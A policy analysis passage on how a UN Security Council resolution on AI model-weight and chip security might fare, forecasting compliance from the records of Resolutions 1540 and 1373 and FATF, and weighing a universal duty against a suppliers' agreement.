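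The main argument against open weights is that, after release, no company sees the misuse and users can remove the safeguards. By contrast, when Anthropic found users employing its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it could ban them because Claude runs on systems it oversees. Pan and Cheng conclude that detecting misuse of open-weight models is no longer realistic. They propose a global tax on AI products that rises with a product's evaluated contribution to weapons risks, which would give developers a reason to add safeguards or restrict access. The Security Council has never levied a tax, and Pan and Cheng would leave the details to a group of experts under the General Assembly.

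The clause with the best chance would probably forbid publication only of models that an agreed test had shown to give substantial help with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, similar to the release ban that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Governments could defend it as an extension of Resolution 1540's purpose, and it would not affect most open-weight models. It would depend heavily on testing before release, and a government would have to be willing to stop one of its own companies from publishing a finished model while a foreign competitor might be about to release a similar one.

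## What the 1540 record predicts for an AI resolution

The Security Council could adopt a text like the one above only if the United States and China both accepted it, which looks unlikely at present. The forecasts here therefore assume adoption and start from that day. They are judgements based on the record of Resolution 1540, and their ranges are wide because that record is a single case.

### A forecast from the day of adoption

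| Measure | Resolution 1540 | AI resolution | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reports after six months | 31% of UN members | better, perhaps 40–60% | most states could declare in one line that they hold nothing |
| First reports after two years | 68% | better, perhaps 75–90% | the same, and many governments already have a contact official |
| First reports after four years | 81% | slightly better, perhaps 85–95% | the last states to report are the least able or willing |
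| Long-run ceiling | 96% | about the same | war and indifference would still stop a few |
| Laws that prohibit | 51% of possible measures after seven years, 77% after 16 | better for theft, much worse for publication | many states already punish hacking, but no treaty covers the rest |
| Physical security measures | 37% after seven years, 40% after 16 | better among states that hold weights or chips | a few rich companies would do most of the work |
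| Help delivered | at most 18 of 38 requests closed, 2016–2022 | fewer requests, but harder to meet | few people have the skills, and most work for companies or spy agencies |
| Staffing | six experts in nine posts | worse | the UN would compete with AI companies for staff |

The higher forecasts for reporting depend mostly on the one-line declaration, whose advantage is easy to overstate. Governments could send something nearly as short in 2004, yet 132 missed the deadline, perhaps partly because many did not know what the Committee wanted. An AI committee would probably repeat that result if it left the format open, as the 1540 Committee still does, and do better if it sent every government a one-page form in its first week.

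According to UNODA, 157 states had named a national contact for Resolution 1540 by March 2026, so there are now people to send the form to. Many of these officials know more about customs and chemicals than about data centres, but they could at least find the right ministry.

How many states would be recorded as having the required laws depends on what a future matrix counts. If a general law against computer crime earned an X, most states could immediately fill in part of the AI version of OP2. Few states have any rule on publishing a dangerous model, and the governments with the most to regulate are the least likely to want such a rule.

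An AI resolution's clearest advantage over 1540 is in security. Health ministries had to find pathogens in laboratories they had never inspected, whereas an AI regulator might have to examine only a handful of companies that already want to keep their models from competitors. Security at OpenAI and Anthropic has reportedly been rated at or just below the level meant to stop organised criminals, which suggests that this motive alone isn't enough.

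Assistance would be the hardest part of Resolution 1540 to copy in an AI resolution. In its 2006 report, which UNODA reprints, the 1540 Committee counted 32 states that had asked for assistance in their national reports and 46 that had offered it, yet most requests produced no assistance for years. Offers would probably be fewer for AI, because a government that knows how to defend model weights also knows how to steal them and may prefer not to teach either skill.

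### Why reports on terrorism arrived much faster

The Council has given every state one other order of this kind, Resolution 1373 on terrorism. That resolution also requested a first report, but it gave states 90 days to send it, half the time that Resolution 1540 allowed.

| Time since adoption | First reports, Resolution 1373 | First reports, Resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|
| Three to four months | 117 of 189 (62%) | no figure |
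| Six months | about 143 (up to 76%) | 59 of 191 (31%) |
| Seven to nine months | 160 of 189 (85%) | 86 of 191 (45%) |
| About a year | 174 of 190 (92%) | 119 of 191 (62%) |
| 18 months | all but three (98%) | all but 67 (65%) |
| Two years | all (100%) | 129 of 191 (68%) |

The figures for Resolution 1373 come mostly from Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador who first chaired its committee. The six-month figure, from a UN Security Council record of April 2002, includes a few reports from organisations or territories that are not UN members. According to UN Press, Greenstock told reporters in January 2002 that the UN would normally expect a response rate of about 50 per cent for reports of this sort. By that standard Resolution 1373 did unusually well and Resolution 1540 rather badly, so a forecast for an AI resolution based on the 1540 record alone may be too pessimistic.

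The wording of the request does not explain the gap. The Council only "called upon" states to report under 1540, and it had done the same under 1373, according to a letter in the records of the UN Security Council (2003). Ministers described reporting as an obligation in January 2003, but more than nine in ten states had already reported by then.

The attacks of September 2001 were probably the biggest cause. Greenstock said in April 2003 that it had taken an atrocity less than five miles from the Council chamber to produce such standards, and he warned that memories could fade (UN News, *Security Council calls on UN Member States to submit counter-terrorism reports*, 2003). No comparable event prompted Resolution 1540.

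The counter-terrorism committee also worked much harder than the 1540 Committee. It held 40 meetings and 83 subcommittee meetings in its first year, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Considers Terrorists Threats to International Peace, Security* (2002). The 1540 Committee held 14 formal meetings and 50 subcommittee meetings in nearly two years. Greenstock's experts aimed to process 15 reports a week. He told the UN Security Council that after 18 months his committee had received 343 reports, including second and third ones, and had sent 243 detailed letters in reply. At the same point, the 1540 Committee had employed its full team of eight experts for about five months.

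In October 2002 Greenstock also named seven governments that had not written at all: Chad, Dominica, Equatorial Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Swaziland and Tonga. Six months later the Council itself named São Tomé and Príncipe, Swaziland and Vanuatu as the last three without a report. By October 2003 all of them had reported, according to UN Press. Most of these countries are poor or very small, so a lack of staff cannot fully explain why so many similar states ignored Resolution 1540 for years. They had fewer requests to answer in 2002, though, and some may have tired of writing to Council committees by 2004.

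Two cases are too few to separate these causes, but the comparison suggests that the forecast depends most on what prompts the resolution. If the Council acted after an attack that investigators had traced to a stolen model, reporting might follow the course it took under 1373. If the resolution came out of patient diplomacy, reporting would more likely resemble that under 1540, with some improvement from a simpler form.

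Even under Resolution 1373, states did well mainly on their first reports. In April 2003, 51 states were late with a follow-up report, and 48 were late that October. Colombia's ambassador, Andrés Franco, had warned the Council a year earlier that states might mistake answering the committee for success against terrorism, and that the reporting system could become exhausted. Greenstock said his committee would never declare a state fully compliant and had not yet reached the question of enforcement.

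Resolution 1373 seems to have sped up ratification of counter-terrorism treaties. The number of states that had ratified all 12 terrorism conventions rose from two to 24 in its first year. By mid-2003, ratifications had risen by 71 per cent for the terrorist bombings convention and 94 per cent for the terrorist financing convention, a speaker told the UN Security Council. Some governments would have ratified after the September 11th attacks even without the resolution. But the resolution's committee could point governments to finished treaties, and an AI committee would have none to recommend.

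### What a price for failure adds

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), whose standards prompted many of the financing laws in the 1540 matrices, is a different kind of comparator. It cannot bind anyone, but its 40 recommendations tell governments how to stop money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes. Assessors grade each country on its laws and, separately, on how well they work. A country that fails can be put on FATF's public list, which invites closer scrutiny from members, according to the trade news site CoinGeek.

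According to FATF (2022), 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. The average share of 1540 measures in place rose from 41 to about 54 per cent between 2011 and 2020. The two scales differ, since FATF gives a share of countries and the 1540 figure is a share of fields in a table. FATF was also assessing its own work when it credited its reviews for the rise. But a gap this large is hard to explain by measurement alone, and it suggests that a voluntary standard with consequences for failure can move legislatures faster than a binding one without them.

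Countries scored poorly on results. Of the 120 assessed, 97 per cent had only low or moderate effectiveness at getting banks and other businesses to prevent these crimes. About 10 per cent supervised those businesses effectively. About half had adequate laws to reveal who really owns a company, and only 9 per cent applied them well. FATF complained that many countries took a "tick box" approach.

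A law against stealing model weights does little if the company's servers are easy to enter. FATF's experience suggests that pressure on governments would produce such laws long before it produced secure servers. An AI regulator would have a much easier job than a bank supervisor, who may be responsible for thousands of lenders, estate agents and lawyers. But it would still have to judge security in practice, and FATF's low marks are a reason not to assume that it would do so.

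### Whether the duty would come too late

Sceptics of an AI resolution can point to Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. About two-thirds of governments took two years, or nearly that, to report under Resolution 1540. A two-year delay for AI would be about six times the lag between open and closed models. Laws would take even longer. Seven years after Resolution 1540 passed, states had adopted about half of the prohibitions that OP2 requires. Anything a closed model could do on the day of the vote would be available for download long before most parliaments acted.

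This argument wrongly equates two delays. Governments' delay in reporting or legislating happens once, at the start. After that, the duty would protect each new model from the day its developer finished it. Companies can also improve their security before their government reports, and RAND thinks an organisation could reach SL3 in six to 12 months, or about two or three lags.

The short lag between closed and published models is the more serious problem. If developers keep publishing models that match the closed ones four months later, even perfect security for closed weights would delay the spread of each capability by about four months, however promptly states complied. That might be enough time to patch software that a new model could attack, but it would not be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

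So the speed argument is decisive when publishing models stays legal and open models match closed ones in dangerous skills. It loses most of its force if governments agree to hold back the few models that fail a test for weapons capabilities. It also has little bearing on chips, which cannot be downloaded.

### Counting states or counting chips

The average state tells us little about AI security, since it has almost nothing to secure. A better measure would weight each country by what it holds. Suppose, following Epoch AI's rough figures, that the United States has 75 per cent of the relevant computing power, China 15 per cent and all other states 10 per cent. Suppose also that the first two carry out 90 per cent of their duties and everyone else 20 per cent. These compliance rates are illustrative. Weighted by holdings, coverage would be

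0.75 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.83,

or 83 per cent. The simple average across 193 states would be 21 per cent. A committee that published only the second number would report a failure when most of the chips were under control.

By the same calculation, if the United States did nothing, perfect compliance by the other 192 members would cover only 25 per cent. Resolution 1540 never depended this much on one country, and outreach to small ministries could not make up for the loss.

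The concentration of chips among a few holders matters for the part of the mandate that deals with training. A group that wants to build its own advanced model needs thousands of chips, so the danger grows with the number that escape control, and a register covering most chips would be useful. The argument for a register is weaker for a group that has stolen a model's weights and needs only one server to run them. It may also weaken over time. If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, holders too small to matter today will matter within a few years.

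### Whether one leak is enough

Greenstock made the opposite argument about terrorism in January 2002. Protecting 95 per cent of the world's territory would not be enough, he said, if terrorists could find support in the remaining 5 per cent. Several speakers at the Council that October also talked about the weakest link.

For model weights, the weak point is any company or data centre that holds a copy. If each holder has a 2 per cent chance of a leak in a given year, and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak among *n* holders is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is 18 per cent a year for ten holders and 64 per cent for 50.

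These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published a reliable leak rate. Holders' risks are also not fully independent, because they buy similar hardware and software and one flaw could expose several of them at once. If each holder's risk stayed at 2 per cent, this overlap would make the chance of at least one leak somewhat lower and the number of models lost in a bad year higher.

The arithmetic still helps with the design. To keep the yearly risk at 18 per cent with 50 holders, each would have to cut its own risk from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Reducing the number of copies may be easier. When security is uneven, improving the weakest holder can reduce the total risk most. If nine holders each have a 0.5 per cent risk and a tenth has a 10 per cent risk, the total is about 14 per cent. Halving the risk at the nine safer holders lowers the total only to 12 per cent, while bringing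 the tenth up to their current standard lowers it to about 5 per cent.

This argument applies when a model can do something dangerous that no published model can, and one copy in the wrong hands would be enough to do it. An 83 per cent coverage rate is then not very reassuring. If an open model with the same ability is about to appear, a leak makes that ability available only a few months early, and the speed argument matters more. Smuggling a crate of chips also has a different effect from leaking a model file, because the new owner cannot copy the chips.

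The weakest-link argument also supports a universal duty less than it seems to. An island with no data centre cannot leak a model. It could register a front company or let a shipment through, which is good reason to include it, but preventing that takes a company register and a customs service that answers questions, rather than 98 possible measures on accounting and physical protection.

### A universal duty or an agreement among suppliers

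If so few governments control the key technology, they could make their own agreement. The likely members would be the United States, China, Taiwan in some form, and the countries that make essential equipment or memory chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Taiwan already belongs to the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory, which is a precedent for including it alongside China. The group could revise a threshold without asking the fifteen members of the Security Council. It could also refuse chips to a country that let them disappear, which the Council probably would not do.

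FATF began in much this way. Its 39 members, 37 countries or territories and two regional organisations, account for about 85 per cent of the world economy. They write the standards, which nine regional bodies spread to most other jurisdictions. More than 80 per cent of members understood and responded well to their risks, compared with 19 per cent of the countries that belonged only to a regional body. Members are generally richer, so membership may not explain the difference.

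The main objection to a suppliers' group is that outsiders would resent it as a cartel that uses security to justify protecting its members' profits. Pakistan and India raised similar objections to export controls in 2004, and many more governments want advanced chips today than wanted centrifuge parts then.

A group of American allies without China would be easier to form, but it would mostly extend existing American export controls. It could not restrict Chinese closed models, and Beijing would have good reason to help buyers avoid its rules. If the group included China, it would have to strike nearly the same bargain that blocks a Council resolution. A smaller forum would therefore remove Russia's veto and the need for wording that suits every elected member, but it would not remove the biggest obstacle.

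The best argument for a universal duty is that it covers transit countries. The Khan network worked through Malaysia and Dubai, neither of which was a supplier of nuclear technology in the usual sense. A Council order gives customs officials in such places a reason to inspect shipments that their trade ministry would rather leave alone. But Malaysia introduced its permit rule for American AI chips without one, so pressure from a single large supplier can also work, at least on a country that wants to keep buying.

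A duty can also survive without a UN body to monitor it. After Russia vetoed the panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea, the sanctions stayed in force, and eleven states set up their own monitoring team. In September 2026 the team reported that North Korean workers abroad had earned up to $800 million in 2025, according to a British government release carried by Newsroom America. The eleven also asked the Council to restore the panel, presumably because their reports carry less weight with governments outside the group. Britain has also told the General Assembly that sanctions on Iran still bind every state, although vetoes ended the panel on Iran.

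These cases suggest how an AI monitor inside the Council might end. Kenyon (2026) notes in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* that the North Korea panel's last report confirmed several Russian violations. An honest monitor of AI security would eventually have to report on an American or Chinese company. The Council would probably tolerate experts who collect laws, as it has with the 1540 Group of Experts, but any inspection would have to happen elsewhere.

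On balance, the evidence favours starting with the suppliers. Because supply is concentrated, they could cover most of the risk and act sooner than 193 parliaments. They could also write the common list of chips and models that a resolution needs, much as older export-control groups did for Resolution 1540. The Council could then add a short universal duty against theft and trafficking. That duty would become more urgent if the number of holders grew quickly, or if smugglers moved most of the trade through countries outside the group. If the United States and China can't agree on the suppliers' version, there is little point in drafting the universal duty.

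### Which changes to the 1540 design have evidence behind them

The easiest change is to hire staff first. Under Resolution 1540, the deadline for reports passed in 2004, months before any expert started work, while the counter-terrorism committee under Resolution 1373 was reading reports within weeks of receiving them. The sponsor of an AI resolution could count the first deadline from the day a minimum number of experts is in place, which would delay reports by a few months. The Council could also require states to reply on a standard form, with a box for those that hold nothing, and let the committee set later dates. Follow-up under Resolution 1373 was never complete, but its committee knew which states were late, whereas Resolution 1540 has set no date for a second report.

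The record of Resolution 1373 gives some support for naming late states in a Council statement. Such a statement worked in 2003, when only three governments had yet to report. More than 60 had yet to report at the same point after Resolution 1540 was adopted, and naming that many would probably have embarrassed each one less. The 1540 Committee published a list of missing reports, so a list by itself probably does little unless the Council draws attention to it.

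A state's duties should depend on what it holds. Every state could prohibit theft and answer questions about shipments, while only those with covered weights or large clusters would have to report on their security in detail. The 2016 matrices for Resolution 1540 did not distinguish between states in this way. The holders' reports should cover practice as well as law, with a separate score for each, as in FATF's reviews. FATF would have looked far more successful if it had published only its 76 per cent figure for law.

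Companies could do much of the checking. According to UNODA, DHL's trade-law chief told the 1540 experts in March 2026 that the company screens its shipments, customers and vendors against UN, American and European sanctions lists. Chip sellers and cloud providers could do the same for large orders, and a government could audit a dozen of them more easily than search every parcel. This is a sensible inference from other trades, but no one has yet measured how many illicit sales such screening stops.

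The 1540 record supports financing assistance through a fund with its own money. Madagascar's request for help waited because no donor had to pay for it. An AI fund could be small if it concentrated on customs services at transit hubs, and chip makers could reasonably contribute. The evidence is mainly that voluntary assistance failed, which makes a fund a good bet but doesn't show that it would work.

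Voting rules need the biggest change and are the least likely to get it. Under the 1540 Committee's no-objection procedure, one member could keep an outdated threshold in place. A two-thirds vote on technical updates would solve this, but Russia would almost certainly oppose it, China probably would too, and the United States might not want fourteen other governments to decide which of its companies' models need protection. An expiry date is more realistic. The threshold would lapse into a stricter default unless members agreed on a new one, so a member that refused to negotiate would face tighter control.
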